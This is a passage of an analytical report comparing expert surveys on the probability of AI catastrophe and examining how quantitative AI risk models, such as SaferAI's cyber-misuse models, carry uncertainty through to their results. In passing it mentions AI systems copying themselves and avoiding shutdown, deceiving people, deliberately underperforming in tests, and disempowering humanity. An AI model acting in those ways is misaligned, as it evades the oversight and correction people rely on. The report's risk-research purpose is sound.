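In surveys published in 2026, experts put the chance of a disaster caused by AI at anywhere from 0.08% to 62%. Much of that gap exists because the questions covered different disasters and periods. But people who answer the same question also disagree widely. In 2023, two groups spent eight weeks discussing their reasons with each other, and their answers still differed by a factor of about 170 at the end.

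### Three recent surveys

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks specialists for forecasts about AI. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

The panel's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered two sizes of disaster, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The smaller is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The larger is an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. For the larger, the institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant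 in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and divided AI risk into 24 types, such as cyberattacks and false information. For each type they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years.

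The third survey, from February 2026, covers attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. Of the respondents, 59 agreed to make their answers public.

| Who answered | Harm | By | Estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% | Superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
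| LEAP experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2030 | Median 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid | Factor of about 12 between scenarios |
| LEAP experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2050 | Median 1% if slow, 5% if rapid | Factor of 5 |
| LEAP experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid | Factor of 5 |
| Delphi panel | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% | 95% interval for the mean: 16.9% to 26.4% |
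| 59 AI safety leaders | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% | Middle half 14% to 50%, full range 5% to 95% |

The figures in the last column measure different things. The range of 5% to 95% shows how much individual safety leaders disagree. The Delphi interval shows only how much the panel's average might have changed with a different sample of experts. A larger panel would have narrowed the interval even if the experts had disagreed just as much. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts on the panel diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

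The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments take no new precautions. Dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, had the highest estimate. With practical, cost-effective precautions, that estimate falls to 12%, and the estimates for all 24 risks stay above 5%. We can't add these estimates up to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap and one disaster would make others more likely.

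### From 50 deaths to all of humanity

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so human extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the smallest event that meets LEAP's lower threshold. That is a difference of eight orders of magnitude, while the vCJD projections from 2000 spanned a little over three.

The probabilities fall much more slowly than the death toll rises. For 2050, the threshold of 10% of humanity is about 16 million times higher than the threshold of 50 deaths, but the median expert's probability is only 12 to 62 times lower. If both estimates were on one smooth curve, each tenfold increase in deaths would reduce the probability by 30% to 45%.

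One explanation is that the experts had different causes in mind for the two events. For the smaller one, they most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, which seem unlikely to kill hundreds of millions of people. Another explanation is that people adjust their answers too little when the harm gets larger. In the forecasters' written reasons, the Forecasting Research Institute found one argument for a steeper fall in probability. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

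The surveys also count financial losses as an alternative to deaths, at very different rates. In the LEAP question, $100 billion is equivalent to 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. On the Delphi scale, the same sum is equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. If we value preventing a death at $10 million, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths. The LEAP threshold is therefore easier to reach through deaths, and the Delphi threshold through financial losses.

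Losses can also build up without any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues first tried a threshold of $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expected $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow. An expert who added up five years of AI-enabled fraud could therefore reach $100 billion fairly easily. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the experts had rated the severity of harm over a five-year period.

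The Delphi scale covers ten kinds of harm, and its catastrophic level includes outcomes such as a total surveillance state. MIT FutureTech, which published the scale, notes that experts had to choose the highest level that any kind of harm reached. The 21.5% is therefore not the chance that AI will kill a million people, and nobody can work out that chance from it.

These definitions help to explain an apparent contradiction between the two panels. LEAP experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance that it happens by 2050 gives about a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for a catastrophe from just one of 24 risks by 2030, even though its death threshold is 20,000 times higher. The type of average also matters, because a few very high answers can raise the Delphi mean but would barely affect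 LEAP's median.

The safety leaders' difficulty was with the word "disempowerment". One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another asked how much control most people have over their lives even today. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give very different answers.

### How the period changes the gap

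The best evidence on the effect of the period comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, because the same people answered the same question for three dates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe how specialists and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and spent four months trying to persuade each other. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters. These were the medians for human extinction caused by AI:

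| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 200 | about 37 | about 8 |

The two groups' estimates are closer together for 2100 than for 2030 if we compare ratios, but further apart if we subtract. The difference grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Both groups thought extinction by 2030 almost impossible, and few people have practice telling a chance of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in a million. The ratio of 200 between their 2030 estimates may therefore be a poor measure of how differently they saw the next few years. It still matters to anyone who multiplies these probabilities by the number of people who would die, because the expected deaths also differ by a factor of 200.

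### Who answers

For the period to 2100, the safety leaders' median estimate is 25%, about eight times the median for the tournament's AI experts, which is in turn about eight times the median for the superforecasters. The gap between the safety leaders and the AI experts is probably due in part to the broader definition of harm, and probably also in part to selection, since people who think the danger is tiny rarely choose to work on preventing it.

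Selection bias also affects the other surveys, but less. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations to 826 people, 20% of whom completed the survey, and recruited others through a public form. They warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Their experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worried them most.

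Some well-known sceptics refuse to state a probability, so surveys that rely on stated probabilities may leave out many of the lowest estimates. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for example, has said only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

Superforecasters are more optimistic than experts mainly about the most extreme outcomes. In 2026 their median for the smaller LEAP event was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. The public gave a lower estimate than either group for that event in 2026, but in a survey alongside the 2022 tournament, the public's median for extinction from AI was 2%, five times the superforecasters' figure.

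The medians also hide most of the disagreement. Among the superforecasters in 2022, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest, leaving out those who answered exactly zero. Such a ratio depends on one or two unusual people, so the middle 90% of answers is a better measure. For experts and superforecasters together, again without the zeros, it ran from about 1 in a million to 37%, a range of more than five orders of magnitude.

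### Percentages or odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they asked for percentages, the median chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up survey they asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". They also gave examples of other probabilities, including:

- a coin landing tails (1 in 2)
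- dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

The median chance of extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower than before, and the median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The change in format therefore moved both estimates by almost six orders of magnitude. In the second format, the typical respondent thought AI was a third as likely to end humanity as a random baby was to become president.

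The organisers had changed two things at once. Asking for odds may lead people to give tiny numbers, because they mostly see odds used for lotteries and other rare events, and percentages used for things like elections. Or the examples may have acted as anchors, numbers that pull later answers towards them. To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask for percentages with the same examples, and for odds without them.

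Neither median is a good measure of what the public believes. Most respondents had probably never thought about the chance of extinction as a number, so they had to make one up. Someone who thinks AI could end humanity but almost certainly won't might write 1% in one survey and 1 in 10 million in the other without changing their mind.

The format's effect on experts is much less clear. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute argued that it was probably smaller, since most experts had already formed views on the subject. That is plausible, but the experts may have had their own anchors. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that many others had treated the listed estimates of about 10% as the highest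 they could respectably give. Even if the effect were 75,000 times smaller for experts than for the public, it could still change experts' answers by a factor of eight, which is the whole gap between the two groups for 2100.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), suggests that wording affects specialists' estimates. Each participant received one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% for future AI advances in general, 5% for the same question with a 100-year limit, and 10% for people failing to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause either outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the probability for AI overall. Different people answered each version, which may explain part of the difference, but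 describing a specific danger may also have made it seem more likely.

Researchers can also misreport their own questions. In one LEAP question, panelists predicted what the panel itself would say in 2030 about the speed of AI progress, rather than the speed itself. A critic writing as titotal showed that the first report had blurred this distinction. The Forecasting Research Institute then revised both the report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*, according to the discussion under the post.

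### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each one

Experts can be unsure of their own answers as well as disagree with each other. On questions with a numerical outcome, such as the share of working hours that will involve AI, LEAP asks each expert for the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below. Murphy and colleagues used these answers to estimate a full distribution for each expert, then combined the distributions.

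Suppose one expert thinks the outcome will be either 10 or 30, with equal probability, and another thinks it will be either 30 or 50, also with equal probability. Each expert's distribution has a variance of 100. Their averages, 20 and 40, also have a variance of 100. The combined distribution has a variance of 200, half from the experts' uncertainty about their own estimates and half from the disagreement between them.

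Across the questions in LEAP's first three rounds, the split was almost the same as in this example. Experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%. A chart of the experts' medians would leave out about half the variation, as would a careful interview with a single expert.

Those questions were about AI's capabilities and use, so the split may not hold for estimates of harm. It also can't be calculated the same way for a yes-or-no event, because an expert who gives a 10% chance of extinction has already expressed their uncertainty in that number. The expert could also give a range for what they might have said on another day, such as 1% to 30%, but most surveys don't collect one.

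### Eight weeks of discussion

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree so much about extreme risks from AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried and 11 who were sceptical to work together on the question, a method called adversarial collaboration. The worried group were all specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists.

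| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
| After eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 |

Many participants said the arguments they heard were not why they changed their estimates. The ratio of 170 is not typical of experts in general, because the institute chose people who strongly disagreed. It does show how little discussion can achieve, even when people work hard at it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

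The groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and wanted ones that would mostly be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of participants. The sceptics mostly wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, while the worried group cared more about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, so evidence that would change one side's views would often not change the other's.

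Disagreement about whether powerful AI will exist explains little of the gap. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

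Five models of the vCJD epidemic came within a factor of four of each other when they all assumed an average incubation period of 15 to 20 years. By contrast, the two groups in 2023 agreed closely on the chance of powerful AI, but their estimates of harm still differed by a factor of 170. Their disagreement comes from several uncertain steps combined, which is one reason to model the steps separately.

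The groups gave much closer estimates of the chance that, within 1,000 years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The groups may have disagreed mainly about timing, as the dates of 2045 and 2450 also suggest, but this question covered more kinds of harm as well as a longer period, so we cannot tell how much of the agreement came from each change.

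These forecasts rested on different ideas about which parts of history are relevant. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Neither starting point is unreasonable. Slow change is the better guide in most forecasting, but it is a poor guide to the first appearance of something new. The extinctions show what a more capable species can do, but the mammals did not design humans and test them first, as people can with AI.

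Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the similar deadlock in their tournament. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This pattern is consistent with confirmation bias, but it could also reflect a sincere belief that the danger will arrive late. The same bias could also affect sceptics.

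### Can past accuracy show who is right?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. One of those outcomes was an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

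The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons. The more accurate individuals did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. So we can't choose between the groups simply by trusting the better short-range forecasters.

The errors about AI count against the sceptics' view that it would develop slowly, but faster progress would probably close only part of the gap. A follow-up question to the 2022 tournament had superforecasters assume that AI would reach roughly human-level general ability, or transform the world comparably, by 2070. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, still a third of the 3% that the AI experts had given without that assumption. The median LEAP expert's estimate for the death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 rises by a similar factor,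 from 2% if progress is slow to 10% if it is rapid. A fivefold increase would raise the sceptics' final estimate from 0.12% to 0.6%, still far below the worried group's 20%.

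## How can a model of AI harm carry its uncertainty through to the result?

The two groups who debated AI risk in 2023 agreed that powerful AI was likely but disagreed about several of the steps that might follow. A quantitative risk model assigns a number to each step. Researchers can replace each number with a range, then run a simulation to get a range for the total. The result depends heavily on whether the steps vary together and on which routes to harm the model leaves out. Even when both are settled, the same model can give a "best estimate" of 10 or 1,800 deaths a year, depending on which kind of average the researchers report.

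### Four factors and nine scenarios

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a set of models of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to criminals and governments who use AI for cyberattacks.

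The team first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. The standard lists it used allow 560 combinations, of which it kept nine, mostly because they were common, realistic and likely to change with AI. In the simplest, an amateur tricks a small company into paying an invoice to the wrong account, and in the most sophisticated, a state agency steals weapons designs.

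In every scenario, the expected damage is a product of four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, because an attacker has to get through several stages, such as breaking in, moving through the network and copying the data. The team took these stages from a standard catalogue of 14 tactics, estimated the chance of completing each stage given success at the previous one, and multiplied the results.

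Suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000. The damage comes to $50 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of gangs by 20%, the attempts each gang makes by 50%, the success rate by 40% and the damage per success by 10%. Each change looks modest on its own, but together they raise the damage to about $139 million a year.

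### From test scores to damage

The team first estimated each factor assuming that attackers get no real help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies. An outside expert reviewed each of these baseline models. To test the reviews, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The team then estimated how AI shifts each factor. Nobody has measured how the number of ransomware gangs depends on the abilities of AI systems, so the team asked experts to infer it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The experts imagined that a particular task was the hardest an AI system could reliably complete, then estimated each factor for attackers who had that system.

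Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For every factor and task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters and answered again. One scenario with ten factors and five tasks per benchmark required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

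This took so much time that the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team instead had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security experts with different backgrounds.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The products form a distribution of expected annual damage. Each repetition uses only one expert's answers, because someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage. Mixing answers from different people would lose that connection.

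### What the cyber models found

With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing showed the largest relative increase. The estimates rose again for a future system that could complete every task in both benchmarks. No single factor drove the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

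In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues think part of the reduction came from the simulated experts' ranges. These were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges, and a narrower range can lower the mean even when the best guess stays the same. For example, a log-normally distributed factor with a median of 10 has a mean of 37 if its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 140, but a mean of only 13 if the interval runs from 3 to 31. Leaving out the upper tail can therefore make AI appear to reduce the harm from attacks.

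The team could compare simulated and human experts only on the ransomware scenario that both had assessed. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies the quantities. If three of them are each 55% lower, the result is about one-eleventh as large. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

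The human experts' distribution was also so skewed that its mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values. In a log-normal distribution, this happens once the 90% interval spans about two orders of magnitude.

### Limits of the cyber models

The ranges do not fully cover extreme events. The experts gave their uncertainty about average values, not about how much harm a single attack or year might bring. An average of $100 million a year could mean a hundred attacks a year that each cost $1 million, or one attack per century that costs $10 billion. These call for very different preparations, but the model gives the same result for both. The fitted distributions also set a maximum for each factor that no simulated value can exceed. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate total risk where rare disasters account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling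 those disasters separately.

There are also good reasons to doubt that language models can stand in for experts. When the human experts considered more capable AI systems, their distributions had heavier tails, which makes sense because nobody has seen such systems in use. The simulated experts' distributions showed no clear pattern. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a system that could do a harder task. They also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, perhaps because five versions of one language model are not really independent.

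Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help to rank risks. Even the rankings seem doubtful for now, since whether a model shows AI increasing or reducing the damage in a scenario can apparently depend on the width of a simulated expert's range. The comparison with human experts covers only one scenario and may not apply to one as different as state espionage.

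The models also assume that attackers can use AI systems without restrictions and that defenders do not improve their methods in response, which biases the estimates upward. They leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which biases the estimates downward.

### Multiplying four uncertain numbers

A simpler example shows how uncertainty builds up in such a product. Suppose the harm from some misuse of AI, in deaths per year, is the product of four independent factors. Each has a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7 in log10 units, meaning that its 90% interval runs from about 14 times below its median to 14 times above. (A probability cannot exceed 1, so a log-normal curve suits the chance of success only while that chance is small.)

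Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, and the standard deviation of a sum of independent quantities is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.7² + 0.7² + 0.7² + 0.7²) = 1.4

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction, so it spans 2 × 1.645 × 1.4 = 4.6 orders of magnitude. If the median is 10 deaths a year, the interval runs from 0.05 to 2,000.

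Each factor spans 2.3 orders of magnitude, so the four spans would add up to 9.2 if the factors always erred in the same direction. The real interval is half as wide because a high value of one factor often meets a low value of another. For the same reason, an upper bound built from the 95th percentile of every factor is too high. It would be about 400,000 deaths a year, and the probability of a toll at least that high is only about 1 in 2,000. The early models of vCJD in donated blood overshot in a similar way, by combining a cautious value for each unknown.

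Learning one factor exactly barely helps, because the other three have a combined standard deviation of 1.2 and the interval still spans 4.0 orders of magnitude. Suppose instead that one factor has a standard deviation of 1.3 and the other three have 0.3 each. The total is again 1.4, so the forecast looks the same. But learning the most uncertain factor now shrinks the interval to 1.7 orders of magnitude, while learning one of the others leaves it at 4.5. The width of the final range doesn't show which case applies, so researchers need to publish the uncertainty of each factor too.

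### Ten deaths or 1,800?

The median in this example is 10 deaths a year, but the mean is about 1,800. For a log-normal distribution with standard deviation s in log10 units, the formula is:

mean = median × 10^(1.15 × s²)

Someone who has to bet on whether there will be more or fewer than 100 deaths should look at the median and nearby percentiles, and bet on fewer. The chance that deaths reach the mean of 1,800 is only about 5%.

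The mean is the right number for estimating how much harm a precaution would prevent on average. Suppose a safety measure reduces the harm by 10%, whatever its size. It would save an average of 180 lives a year, although there is a 50% chance that it would save less than one. A government that judged the measure by the median would value it at one life a year and might reject it. An insurer who set premiums by the median would probably make money for a while but eventually go bankrupt.

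The mean is also much harder to estimate. If the standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1.4, the mean falls to about 455, and if it is 1.6, the mean rises to about 8,900, while the median stays at 10. No expert can reliably tell a standard deviation of 1.2 from one of 1.6, but that difference changes the mean by a factor of almost 20.

A simulation with too few runs can underestimate the mean. Half of the mean comes from outcomes of more than about 330,000 deaths a year, which have a combined probability of roughly 1 in 1,600. A simulation with 1,000 runs has a better than even chance of producing none of them, and its average will then be far too low. Estimating the mean reliably therefore takes either a very large number of runs or, where possible, an exact calculation.

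### Does uncertainty dissolve AI risk?

The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that "means are misleading" when someone multiplies probabilities whose uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. It was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder that put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if advanced AI is invented. The essay's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI system is 1.6%.

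The model breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps, adapted from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith. Catastrophe requires, for example, that people have strong incentives to build advanced AI systems, that safe versions are harder to build than unsafe ones, and that the systems gain enough power to disempower humanity. In a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, the average probabilities for the individual steps ranged from 57% to 97%. Multiplying these averages gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

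The essay then replaces the averages with a simulation. Each of its 5,000 runs picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the answers together. Just over half of the simulated worlds have a risk below 3%, while about 5% have a risk of 50% or more. The figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, which gives very small numbers much more influence than an ordinary mean does.

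The explanation for the many low-risk worlds is correct. A low estimate for one step pulls down the whole product, and no high estimate can make up for it, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a total of about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% would not raise it.

But this does not make 1.6% the chance of catastrophe. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. The essay explains the idea with a quoted example in which a coin toss decides whether the universe contains 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of none. The mean misleads here because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is how likely that number is to be zero.

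Each result of the AI model is already a probability of the event, so the overall probability is the ordinary mean of the results over the possible worlds. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 37%. In 1,000 independent cases like this, we should expect about 185 catastrophes, which matches the ordinary mean of 18.5%. The geometric mean is 1.9%, which would lead us to expect only 19.

When the computer draws the value for each step independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. The simulation's mean should therefore be close to the original 18.7%, and the essay notes that the simple average stays near the Future Fund's estimate. The simulation shows how the risk might be distributed, but it gives no reason to lower the overall probability.

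The geometric mean is also sensitive to small choices about extreme answers. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, so the essay changes every 0% to 1%. Using 0.01% instead would have lowered the geometric mean by about 10% for each such answer, but would have barely changed the ordinary mean.

The essay's other main claim is that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This claim is about the median, so the ordinary mean does not refute it. But it holds only narrowly in the main analysis, and two further analyses contradict it. Only 35% to 40% of the worlds were below 3% in the analysis limited to the 14 self-described experts and in the one based on adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers. The essay still treats both as support because their results have the same skewed shape.

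The essay's practical advice is sounder. If the true risk could be either very low or very high, finding out which is worth a lot of effort, because the best policy differs so much between the two. The essay also makes clear that even a 1.6% risk would justify many precautions.

### Factors that rise together

All these calculations assume that the factors are independent. In the example with four log-normal factors, suppose instead that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The median is still 10 deaths a year, but the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 2.2 orders of magnitude, and the 90% interval spans 7.3, from 0.002 to 44,000 deaths a year.

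The formula then gives a mean of 4.4 million deaths a year, but about 86% of that comes from outcomes in which more people die than are alive. Limiting deaths to the world population of 8.2 billion reduces the mean to about 850,000. The same limit makes almost no difference in the independent version. Anyone who reports a mean from a very wide distribution should check how much of it comes from impossible outcomes.

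There are good reasons to expect correlation in models of AI misuse. If attacks become more likely to succeed, more criminals will attempt them, but the cyber models do not include this link. Murray and colleagues also point out that testers may underestimate what an AI system can do because they did not try hard enough or the system deliberately performed badly. That would make the estimates too low in every scenario at once.

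Fitting a model to data can also make its parameters correlated, as happened with infectiousness and the incubation period in the vCJD models. Drawing the two independently would have produced many simulated epidemics that the data had already ruled out.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* concedes that its method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose a chain has two steps, and half of the respondents answer 90% to both while the other half answer 10% to both. If the model samples the two answers independently, the mean risk is 25%. If it keeps each person's answers together, as the cyber models do, half of the results are 81% and half are 1%, so the mean is 41%. The geometric mean is 9% either way, so it doesn't show the effect of the correlation.

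The essay's survey may show this effect. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average for each step gives 18.7%. We would expect this gap if people who gave high answers for one step tended to give high answers for the others. It could also mean that people do not multiply their own probabilities correctly.

### Pathways outside the model

A chain of steps describes one way for harm to happen. Modellers can add a "leak" term for all the routes they have not described, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first version simple. Setting it to zero can only lower the estimated risk.

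Adding an omitted pathway can multiply the median while barely changing the mean. Suppose another kind of misuse, left out of the example with four independent factors, reliably causes 100 deaths a year. The median rises from 10 to 110, but the mean rises only from about 1,800 to 1,900. The 90% interval now runs from 100 to 2,100, a little over one order of magnitude instead of 4.6. Most of the orders of magnitude in the original interval were below 100 deaths, and values that low were possible only because the model had a single route to harm.

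The same objection applies to the low-risk worlds in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. If a separate route to catastrophe carried a 5% risk in every world, no world would have a total risk below 3%, however low the six answers were. The essay covers only an AI system that escapes human control and explicitly excludes other dangers, such as a country using AI to wage a genocidal war.

Its chain also assumes that only one advanced AI system is ever built. If there were ten, each with an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 15%. The risks would probably not be independent, since a safety method that works for one system may work for the next. But someone who expects developers to keep building such systems cannot use the estimate for one system as the total risk.

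### From a named hazard to a family of curves

In 1996 the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels at which an analysis can treat uncertainty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends aiming for the higher levels when the stakes are high. The examples in this table come from the vCJD and AI estimates discussed so far.

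| Level | What the analysis provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The name of a hazard | BSE might infect people |
| 1 | The worst case for the whole population | AI kills everyone |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound, especially for the groups most at risk | Up to 136,000 vCJD deaths among people with the MM genotype |
| 3 | A single best estimate | A 1.6% risk of catastrophe |
| 4 | One risk curve | The chance of at least 100 deaths, at least 1,000 and so on |
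| 5 | A family of risk curves | Separate curves for different experts or assumptions |

Moving from level 3 to level 5 describes more fully what the analysts do not know. It requires no new data and makes nobody more certain about the harm, although Touzet and colleagues describe these as levels of uncertainty reduction.

A risk curve gives the probability that harm will reach or exceed each possible size. At level 4, a single curve combines chance variation from year to year with ignorance about the quantities in the model. A reader who sees a 2% chance of disaster therefore cannot tell whether the experts agree on 2% or whether most say zero and a few say 20%. Level 5 shows several curves, and the distance between them shows how much the sources disagree.

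Each column below is a risk curve for the example with a median of 10 deaths a year, under one of the three assumptions above.

| Deaths in a year | Independent factors | Correlation of 0.5 | Independent factors, plus 100 deaths from another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 24% | 33% | 100% |
| At least 1,000 | 8% | 18% | 8% |
| At least 10,000 | 1.6% | 9% | 1.6% |
| At least 1 million | 0.02% | 1.2% | 0.02% |

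The omitted route matters most to someone preparing for a hundred deaths, and the correlation matters most to someone preparing for a million. A single curve averaging the three columns would hide this difference.

The SaferAI models come close to level 4. They produce a full distribution, but it describes the average damage per year, so it does not give the chance of a $10 billion loss in a given year. They also merge the experts' answers into one distribution. Since the simulation already draws from one expert at a time, the team could plot a separate curve for each of the nine experts to show how far apart their estimates are. Roberts and colleagues did something similar for vCJD when they repeated their forecast with a different incubation curve.

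## What evidence could narrow estimates of AI harm?

Epidemiologists studying vCJD had comparable deaths to count, new figures every year, and a model that connected those figures to the final toll. No data on AI harm yet has all three qualities. Incident records may eventually have them for common harms such as cyberattacks. Catastrophes are too rare to estimate from counts, so researchers have to look for evidence earlier in the chain of causes. The most informative evidence so far comes from trials of what people can do with AI, especially when forecasters say beforehand how each possible result would change their estimates.

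### What incident counts leave out

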